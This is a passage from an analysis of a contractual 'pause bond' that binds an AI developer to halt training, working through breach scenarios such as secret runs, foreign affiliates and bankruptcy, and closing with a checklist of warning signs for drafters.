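In the honest dispute, E reports that A's model succeeded in 52 of 100 attempts, and A sincerely believes that the simulated network was too easy. If A stops and asks for a retest, F answers within 44 days of the report and A forfeits nothing. In the table, A instead keeps training until F confirms the result on day 44, which makes 42 days of forbidden training. B only has to prove that A trained during the dispute, not that E was right. But if F clears the model, a judge may well refuse to take 15 percent of the company. So the LLC agreement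 should require that the units be held until F reports and returned if the model passes. A would still owe the daily payments for ignoring the pause.

The secret run lasts six months, and an engineer tells E about it a year after it ends. E gathers the records, and B then gives notice. A might claim that it had cured the breach, since the run had stopped and the pause was over. Clause 7 should therefore allow no cure for a run that A's managers knew about. The letters of credit are still valid. If B held an A312 bond instead, it would have about six months left to sue, because that bond allows at most two years from the default.

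Secret training is the most serious weakness in the specimen. A 36 percent chance of losing $205 billion costs A $74 billion on average, so a secret run that gains it $100 billion is still worth the risk. To deter A, B needs about a 68 percent chance of finding the run. Better monitoring and a bounty for engineers would help more than any improvement in the payment terms.

The government's approval counts only if it is a written federal order. The expert then has 14 days to check that A did only what the order required, and B collects nothing. But clause 9(b) transfers the units "whether or not the run is a breach", so A's owners could lose about $165 billion for obeying the law. The LLC agreement should exempt runs that clause 11 permits. The table covers a weaker excuse, in which an official tells A that the government wants it to continue. B can demand payment, and if B is the government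 and does nothing, the fund can. A will argue that official pressure excused it, which makes the breach harder to prove.

The foreign affiliate trains for 90 days in a country whose courts will not enforce an American injunction. B can collect without those courts because the money and the units are in the United States. But local law may stop the affiliate from handing over its records, and A may deny controlling it. The covenant should give A seven days to produce the records, after which the expert can decide on the evidence available. B should also avoid a guarantee issued by a bank in the affiliate's country and backed by A's own bank, since A could ask courts in both countries to stop payment.

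In the last case, A finishes a six-month run and files for bankruptcy on the day the expert signs the certificate. American bankruptcy law automatically halts most attempts to collect from A's property. The bank should still pay the letter of credit on time, because it uses its own money and then seeks repayment from its collateral. Cash in escrow might be stuck for a year or more while a judge decides who owns it. The units would also pass to the fund, but they would be worth very little. B should therefore count only the $40 billion when it asks whether a failing developer would keep its promise.

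### A checklist

| Question about a proposed pause bond | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Is the stake larger than the gain divided by the chance of collection? | The calculation ignores secret runs |
| Who can demand payment? | Only a party that would gain from more training |
| What must that party present? | Proof of its loss, or a final judgment |
| Who holds the money today? | The developer |
| How long does payment take after notice? | Nobody can give a number of days |
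| How does the developer recover a wrongful payment? | The recipient can spend it immediately |
| What if someone finds the breach after the covenant ends? | The developer already has its stake back |
| Does the bond cover affiliates and buyers of the model? | It names only the developer |
| What is left if the developer goes bankrupt? | Mostly its own shares |
| Who can change the terms? | The developer and one other party |
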